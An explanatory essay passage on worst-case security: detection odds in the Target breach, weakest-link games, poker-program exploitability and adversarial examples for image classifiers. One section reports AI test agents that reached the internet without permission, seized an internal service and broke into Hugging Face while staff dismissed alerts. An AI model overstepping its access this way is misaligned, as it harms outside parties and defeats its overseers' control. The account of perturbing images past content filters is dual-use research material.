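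Finally, somebody has to act on the alert. If staff act on a random half of all alerts, the chance that a stage raises an alert they act on drops to 10%, and 48% of intruders escape. If staff instead judge all the alerts from an intrusion the same way, and dismiss them all in half of the cases, 60% escape. This may be closer to what happened at Target. The FireEye alert carried only a generic name, "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought the security team might have taken it for a false alarm.

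| Seven stages, 20% average chance of detection at each | Intruders who escape |
|---|---|
| Independent detectors, staff act on every alert | 21% |
| Independent detectors, staff act on a random half of alerts | 48% |
| Half of intruders use methods that no detector recognizes | 51% |
| Staff dismiss every alert in half of all intrusions | 60% |
| All detectors succeed or fail together | 80% |
| Nobody acts on alerts | 100% |

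It's easy to judge Target's staff too harshly, because the alert that mattered looks obvious only in hindsight. According to Mulligan, the company's systems logged more than a billion events a day, and software reduced these to a few hundred for staff to review. The intruders' activity was among the events they evaluated. At 300 a day, staff would review about 110,000 events a year, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

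A better detector can therefore let more intruders escape. Suppose new software raises the chance of detection at each stage from 20% to 30%, but produces so many extra false alarms that staff can act on only a quarter of alerts instead of half. The share of intruders who escape then rises from 48% to 58%.

### The weakest-link contest

Game theorists also have an exact version of the defender's dilemma, called a weakest-link contest, in which the defender must hold every target to win and the attacker needs to take only one. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, present it as a variant of the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel first described in 1921. In a Blotto game, two players simultaneously divide their budgets among several targets, and whoever spends more on a target wins it.

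In the ordinary game, each player wants to win as much value as possible. Let the defender's budget be *X* and the attacker's *Y*. If both play as well as possible, the defender keeps on average a share *X*/(2*Y*) of the total value when *X* is less than *Y*, and 1 − *Y*/(2*X*) otherwise. With equal budgets, the defender keeps half. In the weakest-link contest with *n* targets, the defender's chance of holding all of them is

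*X*/(2*nY*) if *X* < *nY*, and 1 − *nY*/(2*X*) otherwise.

These are the ordinary formulas with *nY* in place of *Y*, so the defender does exactly as well as in an ordinary contest against an attacker with *n* times the budget. With ten targets and equal budgets, the defender holds out with probability 5%. To raise that to 50%, the defender needs ten times the attacker's budget. Reaching 95% takes 100 times the attacker's budget, and 99% takes 500 times.

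To check the 5%, suppose both budgets are 1 and the attacker picks one of the ten targets at random, then spends a random amount between 0 and 2 on it. A defender who spends 1 on a target has a 50% chance of matching an attack there, but the attack comes there only one time in ten. Each unit of the defender's spending therefore gives at most a 5% chance of holding out, however the defender spreads it. The defender's best strategy is to spend the same random amount on every target. With such a small budget, that means leaving all ten undefended nine times in ten and spending about ten times the budget the rest of the time.

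Few organizations could behave like that. The model allows this strategy because players only have to stay within their budgets on average, which makes the game much easier to solve. The bleak result depends more on the assumptions that the defender loses everything if one target falls, that the attacker needs to win only once, and that an attacker who fails loses only the budget already spent.

If the ten targets are isolated from one another and each holds a tenth of the value, one loss is no longer total and the players are back in the ordinary contest. A defender with the same budget as the attacker then keeps half the value on average, instead of having a 5% chance of keeping everything. Target moved in this direction after the breach. Mulligan told the committee that the company was strengthening the barriers between parts of its network, requiring a second proof of identity in more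 places, and restricting which programs could run on its registers.

If an intruder has to beat seven layers of defense and fails by losing to any of them, he is now the one who must win everywhere. With the roles swapped, the same formula gives an intruder with an equal budget a 1/14 chance of success, or about 7%. If the defender detects him, he may also lose his tools and his foothold, or go to prison.

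Making the model more realistic does not always help the defender. In the basic game, the higher spender always wins the target. Paarporn and Marden also describe a lottery rule, under which a defender who spends *x* against an attacker's *y* holds the target with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If both players spread equal budgets evenly over ten targets, the defender has a 50% chance of holding each one, but only about a 0.1% chance of holding all ten if the outcomes are independent. An attacker under this rule gains by trying every target, because each attempt adds another chance of success.

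### Many paths, each with several layers

Real networks combine both games, because there are many ways in and each has several defenses along it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) puts this into one formula. Suppose there are *m* independent paths to the data, each with *k* independent layers, and an attacker gets past any one layer with probability *b*. The chance of a breach is then

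1 − (1 − *b*^*k*)^*m*.

If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers, the chance of getting through on a single path is 0.1%. With 100 such paths, the chance of a breach is 9.5%. The industry group stresses that its numbers are illustrative and that nobody can measure the real ones.

Either adding a fourth layer to every path or closing 90 of the 100 paths would reduce the 9.5% to about 1%. The Alliance places more emphasis on closing paths, for instance by retiring old systems or cutting connections between them. A single neglected path can also account for most of the risk. In one of its examples, a direct attack on a well-protected database succeeds once in a billion attempts, while one through a developer's personal computer succeeds about once in 2,200. At Target, the comparable path was a contractor's billing account.

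Shared weaknesses can help attackers or defenders, depending on where they are. If the three layers along each path always fail together, each path succeeds 10% of the time and a breach is practically certain. If instead all 100 paths go through one common layer, such as a single login check, and the other two layers on each path stay independent, the chance of a breach falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, because the common layer can block every path. But if an attacker gets past that layer, the chance of a breach rises to 63%.

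### How long intruders go unnoticed

Target's intruders entered the network 30 days before the call from the Department of Justice, about twice the recent norm. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

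If the chance of detection were the same every day, a median of 14 days to detection would imply a risk of about 5% a day, and a median of 122 days about 0.6%. At the higher rate, only 23% of intruders would last 30 days, but 91% of those who needed two days would finish in time. The intruder's dilemma is therefore a much bigger problem for slow attackers than for fast ones, and spies who stay for months are evidently good at keeping their daily risk low.

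Victims still often don't find the intruder themselves. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims were the first to notice in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outsider told them in 34%, as at Target, and the attackers told them in the other 14%, usually to demand a ransom. These figures cover only cases that Mandiant investigated, so they leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed yet and probably many that victims stopped quickly without calling for help.

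Often one group of attackers breaks in and another takes over to do the serious damage. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the groups now prepare the hand-off in advance. Mandiant advises defenders to treat even minor alerts as urgent. That makes sense for any single alert, but a team that already gets hundreds a day would need much more automation to treat them all that way.

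### AI agents as intruders

Until recently, AI played a supporting role in most break-ins. Kutscher wrote that the vast majority of breaches still came from basic human and systemic failures, and that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. But Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a case that appeared in July 2026 as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

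The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got into part of its internal systems, collected credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. The company noticed within days. It used a language model to pick out the security signals that mattered, and several of these together revealed the intrusion. Its AI tools then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days. The case supports Bejtlich's point about visibility, since so much activity left a long trail of evidence. Still, the agents had reached internal data before anybody responded.

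The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had many more chances than Hugging Face to catch them. According to a timeline OpenAI later published, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff investigated but advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity again until 19 July.

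As at Target, software raised the alarm in time, but people judged that it needed little response. The 5 July response was more serious, but it dealt only with the flaw the agents had used, leaving them free to find another. OpenAI concluded that its controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would also restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. Hugging Face made a similar change, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Faster alerts should help against agents that can do this much in a weekend. They would have made less difference at Target, where staff had two days between the first FireEye alert and the first outgoing data.

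## Poker programs: when a small error costs only a small amount

The rules of a card game list every legal move, so researchers can sometimes calculate how much the best possible opponent would win from an imperfect strategy. Nobody can calculate how much the best possible intruder would have taken from Target, because an intruder's options can't all be listed. In one kind of poker, the best opponent would win almost nothing, but in another, some of the best programs of 2016 lost more to a simple method of attack than they would have lost by folding every hand.

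### The most that an opponent can win

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's winnings always equal the other's losses. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, and it can include random choices, such as bluffing with a certain hand one time in five. A best response to a fixed strategy is one that gains the most against it. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by switching. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but each player's average result is the same in all of them. This result is called the value of the game.

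In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time, and the value of the game is zero. If a player instead chooses rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, the best response is to play paper every time, which wins 34% of games and loses 33%. At a dollar a game, the opponent gains an average of one cent per game. A strategy's exploitability is how much less than the value of the game it earns, on average, against the best response. Here it is one cent, compared with a dollar for always playing rock.

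In many games one seat has an advantage, so researchers average the opponent's winnings over both seats. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines exploitability as (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/2, where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the amounts the best possible opponent wins per game from the first and second seats. A pair of strategies, one for each seat, is an epsilon-equilibrium if neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own strategy. A program that uses such a pair and plays both seats equally often has an exploitability of at most ε.

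Such a program loses at most ε per game on average, whatever the opponent does. The best response wins the most, so every other opponent wins the same amount or less. Studying the program gives an opponent no further advantage, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the strategy. (It doesn't assume knowledge of the random choices themselves. A rock-paper-scissors player who follows the equilibrium can still lose every game if the opponent can predict the random-number generator.)

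The same limit applies to each game of a long match. Even if an opponent studies the first 499 games before choosing a strategy for the 500th, the opponent's average gain in that game is still at most ε, because the calculation covers that strategy too. After *n* games, the program's average total loss is at most *n* × ε. This holds only if the program keeps the same strategy and one game doesn't affect the next, for instance because both players start every game with the same number of chips.

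Exploitability measures a poker program's worst-case performance, so an opponent cannot find a strategy that does better against it. The 0.1% failure rate of the filter that fails on 1 input in 1,000 was only an average, and an attacker who found one bad input could make the filter fail every time. A poker program that loses a game also loses only that game's stake, whereas a defender who loses one target in a weakest-link contest loses the whole contest.

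### Cepheus and a lifetime of poker

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before the deal. Researchers usually measure wins and losses in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb per hand.

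Heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player version with fixed bet sizes, has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a near-equilibrium strategy for the whole game. Their program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself. At each decision point, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it was using. In the next round, it chose among the actions with positive regret in proportion to the size of that regret. Their new algorithm, CFR+, never lets a total fall below zero, so the program can return to an action that has long looked bad as soon as it proves useful. The computation made 1,579 passes over the whole game on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. It took 68.5 days, or about 900 years of work for a single core, and filled 10.9 terabytes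 of disk space.

The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. With a big blind of one dollar, a perfect opponent would win about a dollar every 1,000 hands. The team could calculate this because a best response can be computed without going through the entire game. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, by Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, had introduced the method. The results for the two seats also show how close the strategy is to equilibrium. As dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb per hand on average against any opponent. From the other seat, it holds any dealer to at most 89.7 mbb. The true value of being dealer must lie between these two figures, and half of the 2 mbb difference is the exploitability.

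Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially weakly solved", and they based the word "essentially" on how much poker a person could play. Somebody who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands.

The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over *n* hands, the standard deviation of the average result is 5/√*n*, which here is about 0.00064 big blinds. A normally distributed result falls 1.64 or more standard deviations below its average one time in 20. The threshold is therefore

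1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds,

or about 1 mbb per hand. If a strategy's exploitability is below that, even a perfect opponent has at least a 1 in 20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play.

Luck could therefore hide the loss, but the loss is not zero. At 0.986 mbb per hand, the perfect opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds on average over the 70 years, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, so Cepheus would have roughly a 6% chance of finishing ahead. A computer could play far more hands than a person. The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of hands, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After ten lifetimes of play, the expected loss would be almost five standard deviations and easy to detect, but it would still be only a tenth of a cent per hand with a one-dollar big blind.

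The guarantee covers only the game the rules describe. An opponent who could see Cepheus's cards or break into its server could win far more.

### Programs that lost more than a player who always folds

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips. The version used in competitions between programs has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for anyone to compute an exact equilibrium or an exact best response. Until about 2016, the best programs therefore solved a smaller game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, the program matched the real situation to the most similar one in the smaller game and looked up what to do.

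These programs seemed closely matched. At the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, every match among the top three was decided by less than 24 mbb per hand. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, then tested some of the programs against an opponent that tried to exploit them.

The local best response method needs the program's strategy, meaning the probability that it takes each action with each hand. The method starts by treating all the private hands the program might hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 possible pairs of cards, less those that the attacker's own cards rule out. Whenever the program acts, the method multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would act that way with it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the program has a strong hand 10% of the time,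 and raises with 90% of its strong hands and 10% of its weak ones. After a raise, the chance that it has a strong hand goes up from 10% to 50%.

The method then calculates the average winnings from each possible bet. It allows for the chance that the program folds at once, and otherwise assumes that neither player bets again. It picks the best option, or folds if none has a positive expected return. This strategy is crude because it looks only one action ahead, but it follows the rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than a true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

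Slumbot, which finished second in the competition, lost about 4.0 big blinds per hand to this method. Act1, which finished third, lost 3.3, and two older programs from the University of Alberta lost 4.8 and 5.1. A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in one seat and half a big blind in the other, or 0.75 on average, so all four programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every time. Lisý and Bowling could not test the competition's winner, Baby Tartanian8, before their deadline, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

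The method did much better when it waited to bet. Against Slumbot, it won 0.8 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the first round, and 3.8 when it only called in the first two rounds and then chose among the same bets. By waiting, it learned more about Slumbot's cards and let the pot grow before attacking. More of the programs' weakness came from grouping hands than from leaving out bet sizes. The Alberta programs lost almost as much, or slightly more, when the attacker used only bet sizes that their simplified games included.

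A real opponent would find this harder, at least at first, because someone at the table sees only what a program does and would need many hands to estimate the probabilities that Lisý and Bowling could look up. Finding flaws therefore takes more work than their test suggests, though probably not for a rival who can get a copy of the program.

### Why the tournaments missed it

A tournament measures how often a weakness comes up when nobody is looking for it. Suppose a program misplays a situation that occurs in 1 hand in 1,000 and loses 20 big blinds each time. Ordinary opponents gain an average of 0.02 big blinds per hand, about the size of the margins at the 2016 competition. An opponent who can bring the situation about in 1 hand in 10 gains an average of 2 big blinds per hand. The top programs also had similar designs, and they were built to approximate an equilibrium rather than to find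 a particular rival's weaknesses.

Some weaknesses lose nothing against a strong opponent who doesn't adapt. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who nearly always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, because every move does equally well against it. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that loses money even against an equilibrium player. A frequency mistake is a reasonable action that a player chooses too often or too rarely, and it loses money only if the opponent notices and adjusts.

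The limit game is a better test of how much tournaments miss, because researchers can compute a program's exact exploitability. For an extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), Bowling and colleagues played Cepheus against older programs and compared the results with how much each of those programs would lose on average to the opponent that best exploits it.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) | Loss to its best response (mbb per hand) |
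|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 9.2 | 37.1 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 0 | 0.986 |

The losses to Cepheus have a margin of error of about 2.5 mbb. Hyperborean 2009 was two thirds more exploitable than the previous year's version, although it had seemed to be an improvement. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee about the worst case. CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011 did about equally well against Cepheus, although CFR-BR was only a third as exploitable. The figures also show that an equilibrium strategy is cautious, since Cepheus won 18.9 mbb per hand from Hyperborean 2009, about 4% of what a best response would have won.

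A small gap is therefore a guarantee only if it was measured against the worst possible opponent. Cepheus's 0.986 mbb is an upper limit on what anyone can win from it on average. The 24 mbb margins among the no-limit programs give only a lower limit on the losing program's exploitability, because another opponent might win more. Lowering a strategy's exploitability protects it against every opponent, including ones that nobody has built yet, but adjusting a program until it beats local best response might protect it only against that method.

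Head-to-head results are still somewhat informative. Rudolph and colleagues computed exact exploitability for five smaller games, including versions of liar's dice and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, across 7,000 training runs. The kinds of learning algorithm that produced the least exploitable players also tended to do best in direct matches. So a tournament may rank programs correctly but be a poor guide to how much each could lose.

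### Attackers that learn

Local best response can miss serious weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but allowed only a few bet sizes. When local best response was limited to those sizes, it lost 536 mbb per hand, though a full best response would have won 90. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a no-limit program that recomputes its strategy at each decision. The program beat a group of 33 professionals by an average of 486 mbb per hand after adjusting for luck, and local best response lost more than 350 mbb per hand to it. Its developers said this showed only that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search, not that it had none.

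One way to search for a best response is to train an attacker. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary one-player problem, so any method for solving such problems can be used in the search. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and adds that the amount of training an attacker needs is also informative. Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a strategy is to exploit, so two strategies may have the same exploitability although one takes much more training to beat. Researchers have also used trained attackers against strong Go programs.

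In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) attacked ByteRL, the program that won the 2022 competition in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a game in which players build decks of cards and then fight with them. Their attacker learned to imitate ByteRL from about 110,000 games that ByteRL had played against itself, then practiced against it. ByteRL chose the decks for both sides. The attacker won 90.4% of games when the decks came from 32 fixed pools of cards, but only 54.2% when they came from 1,024. More variety clearly made the attack harder to learn, but the researchers stopped training after at most 1,000 rounds, so an attacker trained for longer might have done better.

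Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, repeated the attack on 32 pools and won 90.1% of games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained the same kind of attacker against a new program that looks ahead during play by guessing at cards the opponent might hold and testing its plans against them. The new program won only 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, but it held the attacker to a 61.9% win rate, 28 percentage points lower than ByteRL did. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the attacker gained 0.80 per game on average against ByteRL and 0.24 against the new program.

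The size of that difference is uncertain. Rubin trained only one attacker against each program, and the direct matches used somewhat different settings from the attacks. A version that sampled more possible hands lost 69.3% of games under attack, a worse result that may be due to chance. Both figures are also lower bounds, since a better attacker could win more.

Nobody has yet published the worst-case loss for language models. Provost and colleagues had 14 of them play no-limit hold'em against a strong program that does not adapt to its opponents. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand, compared with about 1,360 for GPT-4. This benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes. They noticed that before the public cards appeared, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with the very best hands, so a clever opponent could fold. They think the models are probably highly exploitable, and they plan to add opponents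 that adapt.

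## Image classifiers: how a tiny error rate puts errors close to every input

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Like the poker programs of 2016, classifiers can do well in ordinary tests but badly against someone who looks for their mistakes. An attacker takes a picture that the classifier gets right and changes its pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

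*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can use this attack to alter a harmful picture so that it gets past an automatic content filter while human viewers still see what it shows.

Adversarial examples can be explained as ordinary errors. In a space with enough dimensions, even very rare errors can be close to almost every input. Many researchers instead took adversarial examples as a sign of a flaw in how people design or train neural networks, which is a more complicated explanation.

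### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, so each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so its space has 3,072 dimensions. The distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance between their points.

Nobody can specify exactly which images show cats, so Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial problem in which the right answer is known for every input. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. Measuring the point's distance from the center would always give the right answer, but a neural network has to learn this rule from examples.

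The team trained a network on 50 million random points and tested it on 10 million new ones from each sphere. It made no mistakes on the test points, so its true error rate on either sphere is very probably below 3 in 10 million.

The researchers then searched for errors, starting each time from a random point that the network classified correctly. They calculated which small step would move the network's output fastest toward the wrong answer, took that step, and returned to the surface of the sphere so that the right answer stayed the same. They repeated this up to 1,000 times. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

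At that error rate, random guessing would take more than 3 million tries on average to find an error, so the search saves an attacker much work. However, it requires access to the network's internal calculations. The effect also depends on the number of dimensions. When the team repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, though some may still have existed.

### Why the errors cannot be far away

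Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a few errors on this problem must have them close to most points. Suppose it labels a fraction *p* of the inner sphere correctly, where *p* is at least one half. The average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most of order

Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of dimensions. Φ⁻¹(*p*) comes from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It is the number of standard deviations above the average that a result stays below with probability *p*. For example, 99% of results are less than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

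The proof relies on the arrangement that keeps a fixed amount of error as far as possible from everything else, which is a single round cap around a pole. On the Earth, a cap with 1% of the surface around the North Pole would reach down to about 78 degrees latitude, and most places would be thousands of kilometers from it. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down to the equivalent of 6 degrees, almost to the equator.

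The cap is so large because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so they average 1/500 and a typical coordinate is only about 0.045. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates. The top 1% of points start at a height of only 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is about 0.10 away from the cap. If the errors are scattered over the sphere instead, they are even closer to a typical point.

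| Error rate on the inner sphere | Φ⁻¹(*p*) | Greatest average distance to an error (*n* = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 0.25 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million, a 10,000-fold improvement, only doubles the distance to the nearest error. By the same approximation, doubling it again would require an error rate of about one in 10²¹. These figures treat the theorem's limit as exact, but when the team measured the distance from a million random points to real caps, the results closely matched the formula.

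They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. In every design, the measured distances were close to the greatest possible for the number of errors. Rearranging the errors therefore would not have helped much on this problem, and a defender could gain real protection only by greatly reducing their number.

### What it takes to have no errors at all

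The theorem gives no limit for a classifier that makes no errors, because Φ⁻¹(*p*) grows without bound as *p* approaches 1. But it grows so slowly that even a very small error rate leaves errors nearby.

One simple network learned to classify every point correctly. It rotates the space, multiplies the square of each coordinate by a weight, and adds up the results. If the total is below 1, it labels the point as inner. The unweighted squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network makes no errors if all 500 weights are between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points, every weight was in that range.

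With only 1 million training points, more than 300 of the 500 weights were outside the range needed for perfect classification. Even so, Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at less than one in 10 billion. Every weight contributes a little to a random point's total, so weights that are too high and too low nearly cancel out. An attacker can move the point toward the coordinates with the highest weights. If one weight is 1.2, the inner-sphere point that lies entirely along that coordinate gets a total of 1.2, and the network labels it as outer.

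In another test, the team set the network's weights so that it made no errors, then kept training it. Its average score on the training measure continued to improve, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Ordinary training improves average performance, and the network could raise its average by giving up accuracy at points that hardly ever come up.

### The same pattern in photographs

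Real photographs don't lie on a sphere, but researchers can create a cloud of points around any photograph by adding random noise to it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used such clouds to predict how close the nearest adversarial example should be to the photograph.

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near a given picture, and the noise added to each number has a standard deviation σ. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is at a distance of

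σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away from the original picture. For a picture with 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away (0.1 × √3072), which is 24 times as far. Noise spreads its changes over 3,072 directions, so it typically moves the picture only about 0.1 along the direction that leads straight to the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into that direction and reach the boundary by moving the picture only 0.23.

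The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on two standard collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in 10 categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000. For most pictures, the nearest error they found was about as far away as the formula predicts. For instance, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The copies were typically at a distance of about 31 from the original, and the formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at 0.246. A search found one at 0.189, and another search, which accepted any wrong label, found one at 0.024.

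A theorem also shows that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. For the original photographs, the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error is only an observed pattern, and it has exceptions. One network for reading handwritten digits became much harder to attack without getting any better at handling noise.

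Because of this link, defenders can check a defense quickly by measuring its accuracy on noisy pictures. Many published defenses had turned out to disrupt only the calculation that attackers use to find errors, leaving the errors in place. Ford and colleagues tested several of these failed defenses, and none improved accuracy in noise, so a simple noise test could have exposed them early. But removing the errors is hard. A network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures reached 99.9% accuracy on its training pictures and only 77.5% on new ones with the same amount of noise.

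### Photographs are not spheres

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that their theorem carries over directly to real images. A sphere is the same in every direction, but images vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors could lie farther from most images than they can on a sphere. To estimate how much farther, they defined a hypothetical error region containing 1% of a set of handwritten digits. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59, while an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. In principle, then, a classifier with a similar error rate could keep its errors about five times as far away.

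This considerably weakens the pessimistic reading of the spheres experiment. On photographs, a small error rate may not force errors to be close to every input, even though the networks people train do have errors that close. This also fits the experience of defenders, who have made networks harder to attack without first making them more accurate.

Kindermans and Staats (2022) raised a different objection in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They suspected that most adversarial examples are not realistic pictures. This is hard to check with photographs because nobody can define exactly what a realistic photograph is, so they used computer-drawn squiggles. The classifier's task was to detect whether a curve crosses itself. A program drew each curve from a list of parameters, so it could compute the right answer for any curve and produce as many curves as the researchers wanted.

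After training on 66 million squiggles, the classifier was right 98.75% of the time. When an attacker could change the pixels by a barely visible amount, accuracy fell to 12.86%. When the attacker could change only the drawing program's parameters, so that every result was a squiggle the program might have drawn, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Most of the remaining errors were on curves that people would also find difficult, such as those that almost touch themselves. Training on noisy squiggles raised accuracy against the pixel attack to 92.84%.

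These results are encouraging for a defender whose opponent can submit only realistic inputs, but someone trying to get a picture past a filter can upload any pixels. Although having to show an object to a camera makes the attack harder, researchers have built adversarial examples that keep working when the viewpoint and size change. The noise defense also weakened as the pictures got larger. When the resolution and the attack size were both doubled, which kept the change per pixel the same, accuracy was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats did not expect the method to scale indefinitely, and they had far more clean training data than anyone has for photographs.

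### Where defenses stand in 2026

The main defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier during training and teach it the right labels for the altered pictures. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In the usual tests, the attacker may change each pixel's color values, which range from 0 to 255, by up to 8 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4 on ImageNet.

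Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the defended models on this ranking with ordinary ones:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust model, ordinary pictures | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Same model under attack | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Best undefended model, ordinary pictures | 99.50% | 91.00% |

On both collections, the attack therefore succeeds on about one in five of the pictures that the best defended model normally gets right. As with the attacks on poker programs, this is a lower limit. The newest model on the ranking dates from 2024, but later work does not suggest a big advance. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) uses four robust ImageNet models, the strongest of which scored 62.3% under attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a training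 method that needs less computation, with which a small network reached about 50% on CIFAR-10.

The defense also makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. If an undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, the defended ImageNet model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers supply more than about 16% of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 7%. Few services receive that many attacked pictures, so the defense is worthwhile mainly where an attacker-caused mistake does much more harm than an ordinary one, which is probably not the case for software that sorts holiday photos.

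Larger models and more data help, but slowly. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models against attacks that need no knowledge of the model, such as drawing colored shapes over a picture or changing its style. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4 points. These two effects partly overlap, because larger models tended to have more training data. The best model still failed on 10.3% of the pictures it got right without the attack. Six people shown pictures covered with one of the harder patterns of shapes were right more than 93% of the time.

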